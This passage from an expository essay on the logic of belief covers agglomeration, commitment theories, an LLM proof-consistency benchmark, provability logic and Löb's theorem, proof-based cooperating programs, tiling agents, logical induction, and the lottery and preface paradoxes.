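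Moses gives the designer two separate tasks, making the required knowledge available to the agent and ensuring that the agent detects that it has this knowledge. Knowledge in this sense sets an upper limit on what a machine can reliably do, though a machine may fall far short of that limit.

Logical omniscience also extends to arithmetic, which makes the gap much larger. A program that stores the number 8,051 counts as knowing that the prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, because this is true at every world where the program stores that number. The same is true for a number several hundred digits long, even though some encryption relies on nobody being able to factor such a number.

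*Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* uses separate operators for implicit and explicit knowledge. An agent implicitly knows whatever is true in every state consistent with its observations, and explicitly knows only what it can derive from those observations by a given set of rules. An eavesdropper on a network can therefore implicitly know that he possesses a message before he has intercepted the pieces that would let him derive this. An agent that explicitly knows two claims also explicitly knows their conjunction only if its rules let it derive the conjunction.

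The construction also applies to trained neural networks, since nothing in it is specific to sensors or simple programs. The backup assistant's local state could be its weights together with the text it is currently reading. Suppose this text always includes the company's documentation, and we count only runs in which the documentation is accurate. If the documentation states that the backup runs every night and covers email, the assistant knows both facts and their conjunction in all three conversations, including the one in which it answers "no". Choosing the runs is harder for facts learned in training, because someone has to decide in which other worlds training would have produced the same weights. Whatever the choices, a network that knows two claims also knows their conjunction, and no experiment on its answers could show otherwise.

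### Three readings of "the machine believes"

We can therefore mean at least three things by B when we apply it to a machine.

| Reading | Bφ is true when | Does agglomeration hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | φ is true at every world compatible with the machine's local state | always |
| Usable belief | the machine can draw on φ when it answers or acts | only if something in the machine combines the two claims |
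| Commitment | what the agent has already accepted binds it to accept φ | only if the norms in force require it |

The cold-store machine believes the conjunction on the information reading, but on the usable-belief reading it believes it only once it has the extra circuit. Most disputes about whether language models combine their beliefs concern usable belief, and researchers disagree about what a model must do to have a usable belief. On the commitment reading, we don't have to answer that question, but we do have to say where the obligation comes from and who has it.

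### Levi on commitment and performance

The philosopher Isaac Levi built his theory of belief around the commitment reading. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, discusses full beliefs, which are claims that an agent treats as settled, with no serious possibility that they are false. He represents an agent's full beliefs by a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences, and this set records what the agent is committed to believing. The agent's performance, meaning what it is disposed to say and do, may fall short of these commitments because of poor memory, limited computing power or emotional disturbance.

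In Levi's example, Jones fully believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, but he may not have worked this out. When he does, his commitments stay the same and only his performance improves. So Levi distinguishes three senses in which Jones can believe something: he may be committed to it, he may have some of the dispositions that go with believing it, or he may have shown those dispositions, for example by answering a question.

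The case for joining full beliefs is strong because the serious possibilities work like the accessible worlds of a Kripke model. This argument does not support joining claims that are only probable. Even for full beliefs, Levi and the philosopher Henry Kyburg disagreed about whether to require closure, as Levi (2012) recalls in *Deductive closure*.

Levi claims that closure describes an agent's obligations. Because no agent can hold infinitely many beliefs, closure is better understood as the standard for judging an agent's answers than as a list of beliefs it ought to have. Levi asks only that an agent live up to its commitments when called upon and, where it cannot, look for ways to do better. It can also escape a commitment by giving up one of the beliefs that produced it. Jones does nothing wrong by never thinking about Sue's father-in-law, but he would fall short if someone asked whether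 Bill was related to Sue and he said no.

If the backup assistant's first two answers expressed full beliefs, its third is a failure of performance by this standard. Levi also requires agents to try to improve, but an assistant with fixed weights and no memory between conversations can't carry a correction from one customer to the next. The company that runs it would have to meet that part of the obligation.

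Olsson (2006) raises a related objection in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*. He argues that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment makes an agent at least somewhat more likely to fulfil it. Within a single conversation, an assistant's earlier answers can have this effect because they remain in the text it reads. Answers given to other customers have no such effect unless the company stores them and feeds them back to the assistant.

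Inconsistency is a more serious difficulty. If the assistant's three answers all express full beliefs, it is committed to every claim, like the agent in the majority model. Olsson explains that an inconsistent state of belief no longer separates serious possibilities from the rest, so it cannot help the agent decide what to give up. Levi eventually concluded that agents must leave such states by routine rather than deliberation. This may be tolerable for a person who contradicts himself occasionally. But for a language model whose answers conflict as often as they seem to on the benchmarks, the closed set would usually contain every claim, unless we build it from far fewer answers, such as those in one conversation.

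### Singh's logic of commitments between agents

Levi's commitments do not depend on anyone else, but in business and in argument people usually commit themselves to someone. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, gives a logic for commitments that software agents make to each other. A dialectical commitment is a position that an agent takes on what is true, possibly only for the sake of argument. A practical commitment is an undertaking to bring something about. A stock quote could be a dialectical commitment about the current price or a practical commitment to sell at that price.

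Let Com(r, u) mean that one particular agent, the debtor, is committed to another, the creditor, that if r then u. Singh does not use Kripke models. His models list, for each moment, pair of agents and condition r, what the debtor is committed to, much as a neighbourhood model lists beliefs. He can therefore choose the rules for conjunction one at a time, and he adopts two:

- Joining: Com(r, u) and Com(r, v) together give Com(r, u∧v).
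- Splitting: Com(r, u∧v) gives Com(r, u), provided that u is not yet true.

Splitting needs its proviso because, for Singh, a commitment ends once its content is true. A merchant who has promised goods and a warranty, and has sent the goods, is still committed to the pair but no longer to the goods alone. For dialectical commitments, "true" can mean established within the argument. The same rule excludes commitments to tautologies, which are always true. Singh's logic therefore has full agglomeration, restricted distribution and no axiom N, whereas Klein, Gratzl and Roy keep distribution and N but give up agglomeration.

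Practical commitments are harder to join. A conjunction is true only when both parts are true at the same moment, but a merchant could ship the goods on Monday and send the warranty on Thursday. Singh's general solution adds a condition to the models. A simpler solution is to use sentences that stay true once they become true, such as "the goods have been shipped".

Two of the other principles that Singh recommends together make every commitment impossible, so one must be dropped. His monotonicity rule lets us strengthen the condition of a commitment, so Com(r, u) gives Com(r∧u, u). His nonvacuity rule forbids any commitment whose condition already implies its content, which rules out Com(r∧u, u). Dropping nonvacuity removes the conflict and leaves both rules for conjunction intact.

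Singh's joining rule applies only to commitments with the same debtor, creditor and condition. If the backup assistant tells one customer that the backup runs every night and that it covers email, it has a commitment to that customer that both claims are true. In the original story, it made the two claims to different people, so it has no such commitment to either of them or to the third customer. On Levi's account, the assistant's commitments do not depend on whom it told.

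### Measuring a language model's epistemic obligations

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, May 2026) proposes a way to measure how well language models meet the commitments that follow from their assertions. An agent that asserts p takes on what the paper calls epistemic obligations, which are further claims that the agent cannot deny without incoherence. For example, an agent that asserts that Paris is the capital of France cannot coherently deny that Paris is a city in France.

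Their measure compares two collections of a model's outputs, or judgments, such as proofs it has written and its separate verdicts on single steps. They take as basic the relation of one judgment ruling out another. If f is the fraction of judgments in one collection that at least one judgment in the other rules out, the simplest score is 1 − f. They use a version that penalises small amounts of conflict more heavily:

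index = 1 − log(1 + 5f) / log 6

A score of 1 means no conflict, and 0 means that every judgment in the collection conflicts with something in the other.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou applied the index to nine models that had each written proofs for 300 problems in propositional logic. Each proof step is a claim that one sentence follows from at most five others, so a program can check it. From each proof with a logical error, they took one faulty step and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. In every case the model answered no and gave a counterexample. For instance, GPT-5.2 had inferred the sentence A15 from "A16 or A15" in the middle of a proof, but rejected this inference when asked about it alone.

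| Model | Proofs with a step the model itself rejects | Share of 300 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

The shares are easier to interpret than the index. GPT-5.2's own verdicts conflicted with 19% of its proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the chance of a conflict at nearly 40% because they read the index as a probability. This reading is wrong because the index uses a logarithm. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had such conflicts in more than half of their proofs. The shares may be too low, because the models did not have to judge the correct steps and might have rejected some of them.

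In Levi's terms, these are failures of performance by models that can do better when asked. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that a model could therefore find and repair its own mistakes. The failures resemble violations of distribution more than of agglomeration. If we treat a proof as the claim that all its steps are valid, the model asserts a conjunction and then denies one of the conjuncts. Even the best of the nine models did this in about one proof in five.

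The index cannot detect failures of agglomeration because it tests pairwise consistency, counting a conflict only when a single judgment rules out another. The backup assistant's "yes" to p does not rule out its "no" to p∧q, and neither does its "yes" to q. Comparing the first two answers with the third therefore gives f = 0 and a perfect score of 1. To test joint consistency, the index would have to count cases where several judgments together rule out another.

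## Agents whose beliefs are the theorems they can prove

Suppose an idealised agent believes exactly what some formal theory proves. The theory is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians write □φ for "φ is provable", so for this agent □φ also means "the agent believes φ".

If the agent believes p and believes q, it also believes p∧q, because writing the proof of p, then the proof of q, then the line p∧q gives a proof of p∧q. A short procedure therefore turns the two beliefs into the third, whereas the cold-store machine counted as knowing a conjunction that nothing in it computed.

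PA can also express claims about what PA proves. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so "PA proves φ" becomes a claim about numbers. The agent can therefore have beliefs about its own beliefs.

### Provability logic

The logic of this operator is GL, named after Gödel and Martin Löb. It is a normal modal logic, so it has axiom K and necessitation, and it adds Löb's axiom:

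□(□p → p) → □p

Under this axiom, an agent that believes "if I believe p, then p is true" also believes p. This would be an odd rule for people, because someone can trust her own judgment about whether it will rain without believing that it will rain.

Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that every modal principle PA can prove about its own provability is a theorem of GL. According to the encyclopedia article *Provability Logic*, Krister Segerberg had already found Kripke models for GL in 1971, unaware of its link to arithmetic. His models also give a procedure for deciding whether any sentence is a theorem of GL.

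In a Kripke model for GL, the arrows between worlds are transitive and never form an infinite ascending chain. This rules out loops, including an arrow from a world to itself. PlanetMath's *modal logic GL* proves that Löb's axiom holds in such models. Suppose □p is false at a world u. Then p is false at some world accessible from u. Because chains of arrows must end, we can choose such a world w so that p is true at every world accessible from w. Then □p is true at w but p is false there, so □p→p is false at w. Therefore □(□p→p) is false at u, as the axiom requires.

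Axiom 4 is a theorem of GL, but D and 5 are not. Since chains must end, every world either has no arrows leaving it or has an arrow to a world with none. At such an end world, D fails and the agent believes everything. At any other world, the agent cannot rule out that it is at an end world, so it cannot believe that it does not believe a particular sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Provability Logic* derives the corresponding theorem of GL, that if an agent believes it does not believe a particular sentence, then it believes everything.

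### Löb's theorem

The axiom is based on Löb's theorem, by which PA proves φ whenever it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". Löb found the theorem while answering a question from Leon Henkin about a sentence that asserts its own provability. PA can prove that if such a sentence is provable, then it holds, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable.

The proof uses a method of Gödel's to construct a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". PA proves each line below.

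1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) (construction of ψ)
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) (necessitation and K, from 1)
3. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) (K)
4. □ψ → □□ψ (axiom 4, which holds because PA can check any given proof)
5. □ψ → □φ (from 2, 3 and 4)
6. □φ → φ (assumption)
7. □ψ → φ (from 5 and 6)
8. ψ (from 1 and 7)
9. □ψ (necessitation, from 8)
10. φ (from 7 and 9)

At line 3, the agent has to combine its beliefs "if ψ is provable, then φ" and "ψ is provable" to reach φ, which K lets it do. An agent that obeys M and N but not C could not take this step, so this proof would not work for it.

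### Two programs that cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues study a single round between two programs that can read each other's source code.

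Earlier authors had proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This works but is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, the program will defect against a copy that differs only by a comment in the code. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other without end.

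Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate.

Let a be "the first program cooperates with the second" and b be "the second cooperates with the first". The programs' code gives a↔□b and b↔□a, and PA can prove both by inspecting it. The rest of the proof is short:

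1. (□b → a) ∧ (□a → b) (from the code)
2. (□a∧□b) → (a∧b) (from 1)
3. □(a∧b) → (□a∧□b) (distribution)
4. □(a∧b) → (a∧b) (from 2 and 3)
5. a∧b (Löb's theorem, from 4)

Line 3 is the step that depends on a conjoined claim. Löb's theorem applies to one sentence at a time, so the proof applies it to "both programs cooperate" and then uses distribution to recover the separate claims that the programs try to prove. This step does not need agglomeration, though the proof of Löb's theorem does.

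The proof can avoid the conjunction. Applying necessitation and K to □a→b gives □□a→□b. Axiom 4 gives □a→□□a, so □a implies □b, which implies a. PA therefore proves □a→a, and Löb's theorem gives a. The same argument gives b.

Barasz and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on which action a program takes when it finds a proof. The logic itself does not favour cooperation. If each program instead defected exactly when it could prove that the other would defect, the same five lines would prove that both defect, with a and b standing for the two defections.

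*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives the cooperation result and assumes that the formal theory is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Cooperation between FairBots does not need this assumption, because once a proof of b exists, the first program finds it and cooperates. Soundness matters for safety against other opponents, because a FairBot using an unsound theory could cooperate with a program that defects.

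FairBots can cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages or, under some conditions, use different formal theories. They also cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, so they design PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot has to look for this second proof in a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, PrudentBot must prove that PA has no proof that the program cooperates, and PA cannot prove that there is anything it cannot prove.

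A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but it can search all proofs up to a fixed length. Versions of Löb's theorem hold for proofs of limited length, so two such programs still cooperate if the limit is large enough. Barasz and colleagues claim only that this kind of cooperation is possible. They warn that the search might take impossibly long and that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial.

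### What the agent cannot prove about itself

We believe that PA's theorems are true, but the agent cannot prove "whatever I prove is true". By Löb's theorem, it proves □φ→φ only for sentences φ that it already proves. If φ is a contradiction, then □φ→φ is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

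In KD45, the usual logic of belief, the agent instead believes Bφ→φ for every φ. The Euclidean condition gives every accessible world an arrow to itself, which makes Bφ→φ true at every such world. The agent in the three-world model of the backup service was wrong about email, yet it believed that if it believed the backup covered email, then the backup did cover email. Adding Löb's axiom to KD45 would make the agent believe everything, which D forbids, so a single agent can't meet both ideals.

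The agent also cannot always infer a general claim from its instances, even when it believes all of them. Let C(n) be the claim that no proof in PA of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. If PA is consistent, it proves C(n) for each n, because there are only finitely many proofs of that size to check. By agglomeration, it also proves the conjunction of the first n of these claims, for any n. But it does not prove "for every n, C(n)", because that is the claim that PA is consistent.

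No finite number of agglomeration steps reaches the general claim, since each proof can combine only finitely many others. The general claim is also stronger than all of its ordinary instances together, because some possible worlds where all of PA's theorems are true contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. At such a world, C(n) can be true for every ordinary n and still fail for one of the extra numbers.

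### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem became an obstacle for researchers who wanted to design agents that can safely build or modify other agents. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only after proving that the action meets some criterion, such as being safe. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design is willing to pass it on to its successors, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

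Suppose such an agent reasons in PA and considers building a successor that also reasons in PA and follows the same rule. If the agent could foresee all the successor's actions, it could check each one itself. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required tiling to work without such foresight, because a successor may have to do reasoning that its builder has not done. The agent therefore needs a general argument that any action the successor proves safe is safe. For each action, this argument must establish □s→s, where s is the claim that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only if it can already prove s.

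The agent could approve a successor with a weaker theory. If it reasons in PA and also has the axiom that whatever PA proves about safety is true, then it can trust a successor that reasons in PA alone. That successor then faces the original problem and must build one with a still weaker theory. An agent that started with a tower of ten such axioms would allow ten generations, each able to prove less than the last.

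Agents can avoid this obstacle in some settings. Fallenstein and Soares proved that certain proof-based agents can tile in environments about which they can prove some basic properties. Soares (2014) builds on this result in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, showing that causal graphs with a particular structure are one such environment.

Another response is to stop requiring proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Line 3 of the proof suggests why. Suppose an agent believes whatever it considers more than 99% likely. If it believes "if ψ is provable, then φ" and "ψ is provable", the laws of probability guarantee only that it considers φ more than 98% likely, so it need not believe φ. This proof of Löb's theorem therefore does not work for an agent that can believe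 two claims without believing their conjunction.

An agent that escapes the obstacle may still not trust its successors, and Armstrong did not show that it would. Demski and colleagues sketch two positive results, for agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. In the first, the agent picks a complete plan for every situation at once. If a plan's value depends only on outward behaviour, the agent never prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. But this agent makes all its decisions together, so it never has to trust a later one.

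In the second, the agent chooses one action at a time. The proof adds a coordination assumption that if a plan is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each action in it must also look at least as good on its own. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this assumption because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They present the results as preliminary sketches.

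### Logical induction

The agent that believes PA's theorems has no opinion about a sentence until it has a proof, and we idealise it as having all the proofs at once. Mathematicians have limited time and still find some unproved conjectures more likely than others. Ordinary probability theory describes this poorly because it assigns every theorem probability 1, however hard the theorem is to prove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners that learn logical facts gradually.

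Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. Each day, a slow process adds newly proved theorems, and traders buy and sell at the day's prices. A trader's possible gains and losses are calculated using every assignment of truth values that the theorems so far leave open. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such a market for any process of this kind.

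*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid only when someone proved a sentence would price provability. Bets on a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute would be worthless, as would bets on its negation. A logical inductor can give both sentences positive probabilities, which add to 1 in the limit.

Suppose the market prices p∧q at 12 cents and q at 1 cent. These prices are incoherent, because q is true whenever p∧q is. A trader can sell a share in p∧q, buy a share in q, and keep 11 cents. Once the market's theorems establish that p∧q implies q, the trade cannot lose money. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat the trade every day and exploit the market. A logical inductor must therefore correct them eventually.

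Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of every sentence settles towards a limit, and that the limits obey the laws of probability. For conjunctions, this has two consequences:

- The limiting probability of p∧q is at most that of p and at most that of q.
- It is at least the sum of the probabilities of p and q, minus 1.

If p and q both have a limiting probability of 1, as all theorems do, then so does p∧q. Full certainty therefore agglomerates in the limit. But if p and q each have a limiting probability of 0.9, the limiting probability of p∧q could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9.

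A logical inductor achieves some of this coherence before the sentences involved are proved. Given a list of sentence pairs that a program can write out quickly, the inductor assigns probabilities on day n to both sentences in the nth pair and to their conjunction. As n grows, any violation of the two bounds shrinks towards zero, even if the sentences take far longer to settle. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. By day n, a logical inductor learns to assign probabilities that sum to nearly 1 to the three possible outputs for the nth input, long before anyone could run the program on that input.

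The example also shows how logical inductors treat infinitely many claims. For each input, PA can prove, by running the program, that the output is 0, 1 or 2, but it cannot prove this for all inputs. A logical inductor learns to give each instance a probability near 1. The general claim has a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it. Finitely many instances still do not establish the generalisation, but the reasoner can now have a degree of confidence in it.

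Infinitely many uncertain claims can also have a positive probability of all being true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every consistent set of axioms that a program can list, the limiting probability of the first n axioms together never falls below some fixed positive number, however large n is. If a reasoner instead gave each axiom of set theory an independent probability of one half, the probability of the first n together would shrink towards zero as n grew.

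Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones. They avoid the usual paradoxes of self-reference because traders must respond to prices gradually. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who switched abruptly from buying to selling at that price would leave no stable price. If the trader has to move smoothly from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

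None of these results guarantees coherence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a logical inductor could have the prices in the p∧q example on day 17, if it has not yet learned how "and" works for those sentences. The usual formula would then give p a probability of 1,200% given q, so they cap conditional probabilities at 100%. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so setting every price to zero on day 23 would not affect any of the guarantees.

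Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and there are no useful bounds on how long the learning takes. Any finite record of probabilities, however badly it treats conjunctions, could therefore be the start of a logical inductor's output, so the standard cannot be used to test a machine.

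## High probability and the conjunction of many claims

A logical inductor gives each sentence a probability, whereas the belief operator B in a modal logic either applies to a sentence or does not. The simplest way to turn probabilities into beliefs is to choose a threshold, such as 0.95, and count the agent as believing every claim that reaches it. Richard Foley named this view the Lockean thesis in 1992.

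Threshold beliefs obey distribution, because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. They also include every tautology, because tautologies have probability 1. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, require the threshold to be above one half, so that the agent never believes both a claim and its negation. They point out that agglomeration is then the only property missing for logical omniscience.

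If an agent believes every claim whose probability meets a threshold, and only those claims, it can believe two claims without believing their conjunction. Suppose p and q are independent and each has a probability of exactly 0.95. Then p∧q has a probability of about 0.90, so an agent with a threshold of 0.95 believes p and believes q but does not believe p∧q. The same calculation works for any threshold below 1.

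### The lottery and the preface

In 1961 Henry Kyburg showed how badly the Lockean thesis and agglomeration fit together. Take a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and an agent whose threshold is 0.95:

1. The agent is certain that exactly one ticket will win.
2. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing, so by the Lockean thesis the agent believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for all 1,000.
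3. By agglomeration, it believes that every ticket will lose.
4. By step 1, it also believes that some ticket will win.
5. By agglomeration again, it believes a contradiction.

The probability that tickets 1 to k all lose is 1 − k/1,000. It is 0.95 for the first 50 tickets and 0.949 for the first 51, so under the Lockean thesis the agent should stop adding tickets to the conjunction at 50. Under agglomeration, the agent can continue until it believes that all 1,000 tickets lose, which has probability zero. The same problem arises for any higher threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough.

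David Makinson's preface paradox of 1965 has the same structure but involves more ordinary beliefs. An author has checked every claim in her book, yet she writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99:

1. The author believes each claim, because 0.99 is above her threshold of 0.95.
2. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The probability of at least one error is therefore 0.951, and she believes that the book contains an error.
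3. By agglomeration, she believes that all 300 claims are true, which contradicts her belief that there is an error.

With 100 claims, the probability that all are true is about 0.37, and the probability of at least one error is about 0.63. Neither is high enough for belief, so she believes neither that the whole book is true nor that it contains an error. Agglomeration already fails in this shorter book, although her beliefs do not yet conflict.

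The author's 300 claims can all be true, and only the preface makes her beliefs inconsistent. In the lottery, by contrast, the rules guarantee that one of the 1,000 beliefs is false. The numbers for the book depend on the claims being independent. If the backup assistant took 100 answers from a single document that was 99% likely to be entirely correct, the probability that all the answers were true would be at least 0.99.

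### How many claims a threshold tolerates

We can limit the damage without knowing how the claims depend on each other. Call 1 − P(φ) the improbability of φ. A conjunction is false only at worlds where at least one of its parts is false. If we add up the improbabilities of the parts, we count each of these worlds at least once. Therefore:

1 − P(φ₁∧…∧φₙ) ≤ (1 − P(φ₁)) + … + (1 − P(φₙ))

The lottery reaches this bound exactly because no two tickets can both win, so no world is counted twice. If every claim has an improbability of at most e, the conjunction of any n of them meets the threshold as long as n × e is no more than 1 minus the threshold.

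| Probability of each claim | Threshold | Claims that can always be joined | Claims that can be joined if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 50 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 50 | 51 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 100 | 105 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 500 | 692 |

At high thresholds, independence hardly helps. Claims that only just reach the threshold cannot safely be joined at all.

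The bound also shows how many threshold beliefs it takes to produce a conflict. If the improbabilities of a set of beliefs add up to less than 1, the beliefs have some chance of all being true. At a threshold of 0.95, any 19 beliefs are therefore jointly consistent, but in a fair lottery with 20 tickets and one winner, the 20 beliefs that each ticket will lose can't all be true. A higher threshold rules out conflicts among larger groups of beliefs, but no threshold below 1 rules out all conflicts.

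### Giving up agglomeration

Kyburg blamed agglomeration for the lottery paradox, and Foley also rejected agglomeration to keep the Lockean thesis. An agent whose beliefs don't follow this principle can believe that each ticket will lose and that one will win, without believing the conjunction of these claims.

One worry is that such an agent can no longer reason, because we usually accept the conclusion of a valid argument because we believe its premises, and this seems to require conjoining them. But the conclusion is at least as probable as the conjunction of the premises, so the bound applies. Five premises with probability 0.99 each give the conclusion a probability of at least 0.95. With 300 such premises the bound gives no guarantee, and it seems right that someone with a slight doubt about each premise should have a serious doubt about what follows from all of them.

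The threshold rule is harder to defend when the agent learns something. Suppose three horses have equal chances of winning a race, and the agent believes any claim with a probability above 0.65. It believes that horse 1 will not win and that horse 2 will not win, since each claim has a probability of 2/3. It then learns that horse 1 has lost. The probability that horse 2 will not win falls to 1/2, so the agent gives up that belief because it learned something it already believed.

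If an agent believes both p and q, and its beliefs are closed under conjunction, it cannot lose its belief in q by learning p. Closure means that it also believes p∧q, so P(p∧q) is above the threshold for belief. The probability of q given p is P(p∧q)/P(p), which is at least P(p∧q), so q stays above the threshold after the agent learns p.

*Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow, 2023) compares theories of belief by five principles about learning. If an agent believes every claim whose probability is at least a threshold t, its beliefs satisfy only one of these principles, which says that learning something the agent already believed never takes it from believing a claim to believing its negation. Even this principle requires t to be above about 0.62. If p and q both have a probability of at least t, the probability of ¬q given p is at most (1 − t)/t, which is less than t only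 when t is above that figure.

### Giving up the threshold

We could instead keep agglomeration and deny that high probability is enough for belief. The most extreme version raises the threshold to 1. If two claims each have probability 1, so does their conjunction, but very little is certain. An agent that learned by conditioning on new evidence could also never discover that one of its beliefs was wrong, because conditioning cannot lower a probability of 1.

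Many probability theorists drop all-or-nothing belief. On their view, an agent is 99.9% confident that a given ticket will lose and has no further belief about whether it will. This removes the lottery paradox, but an assistant still has to answer yes or no when a customer asks whether the backup runs every night. Its designers need a rule for when its confidence justifies a "yes", and they face the same choice between a threshold and agglomeration.

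A more selective reply is that nobody should believe a ticket will lose based on the odds alone. This may be right about lotteries, but it doesn't solve the problem for the book's author, who has checked each claim in the ordinary way.

Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proposed comparing the probabilities of worlds. The agent rules out a world if another is, say, more than five times as probable, and believes whatever is true at all the remaining worlds. These beliefs agglomerate for the same reason as in a Kripke model. But they can be very improbable, as Goodman and Salow show with a pack of cards. The pack is either ordinary, with probability 0.9, or a trick pack of nothing but aces of spades. The agent will draw one card. If we distinguish worlds by the pack and the card drawn, each of the 52 worlds with an ordinary pack has a probability of about 0.017, while the single world with the trick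 pack has a probability of 0.1. The agent therefore rules out all 52 and believes that it has the trick pack, which it considers only 10% likely.

### Leitgeb's stable sets

Hannes Leitgeb's theory keeps both agglomeration and a threshold, but allows only certain thresholds. A non-empty set X of worlds is stable if its conditional probability P(X|E) = P(X∩E)/P(E) is above one half for every proposition E that has positive probability and is compatible with X. A stable X remains more likely than not whatever the agent learns, unless the agent learns something that rules X out.

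If every world has positive probability, X is stable exactly when each of its worlds is more probable than all the worlds outside X put together. This is because the most damaging evidence leaves open only one world in X and every world outside X. X is then still more likely than not if that one world is more probable than all the worlds outside X combined.

Take three worlds a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15.

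| Set | Its probability | Its least probable world | Probability outside it | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | yes |
| {b} | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | no |
| {c} | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | no |
| {a, b} | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.15 | yes |
| {a, c} | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | no |
| {b, c} | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.6 | no |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | yes |

The set {a, c} is quite probable but fails, because if the agent learned that a was false, the probability of {a, c} would drop to 0.15/0.4 = 0.375.

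The three stable sets fit inside one another, as stable sets always do. Suppose X and Y were both stable, with a world x only in X and a world y only in Y. Then x would have to be more probable than y for X to be stable, and less probable than y for Y to be stable, which is impossible.

Leitgeb identifies the agent's strongest belief, the conjunction of everything it believes, with a stable set. The agent believes whatever is true throughout that set, so the set serves as the set of accessible worlds in a Kripke model, and beliefs agglomerate. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, distinguishes two versions of the theory. Leitgeb's 2013 rule always selects the smallest stable set, so in the example the agent believes that a is the actual world. His 2017 "Humean thesis" allows any stable set. Choosing {a}, {a, b} or {a, b, c} then amounts to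 choosing a Lockean threshold of 0.6, 0.85 or 1, respectively.

Stable beliefs also persist when the agent learns a proposition E that is compatible with its strongest belief X, because the worlds of X where E is true still form a stable set. An agent that follows the 2013 rule therefore keeps all its beliefs after learning E and may add new ones, whereas the agent with the three horses lost a belief.

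### Stability in the lottery and the preface

A fair lottery can be modeled with one world for each ticket, in which that ticket wins. If X leaves out even one world, that world is as probable as any world in X, so X fails the test. Only the set of all worlds is stable. The agent therefore believes that some ticket will win but has no opinion about whether any particular ticket will, even if there are a million of them. This avoids the contradiction because the agent doesn't believe of each ticket that it will lose.

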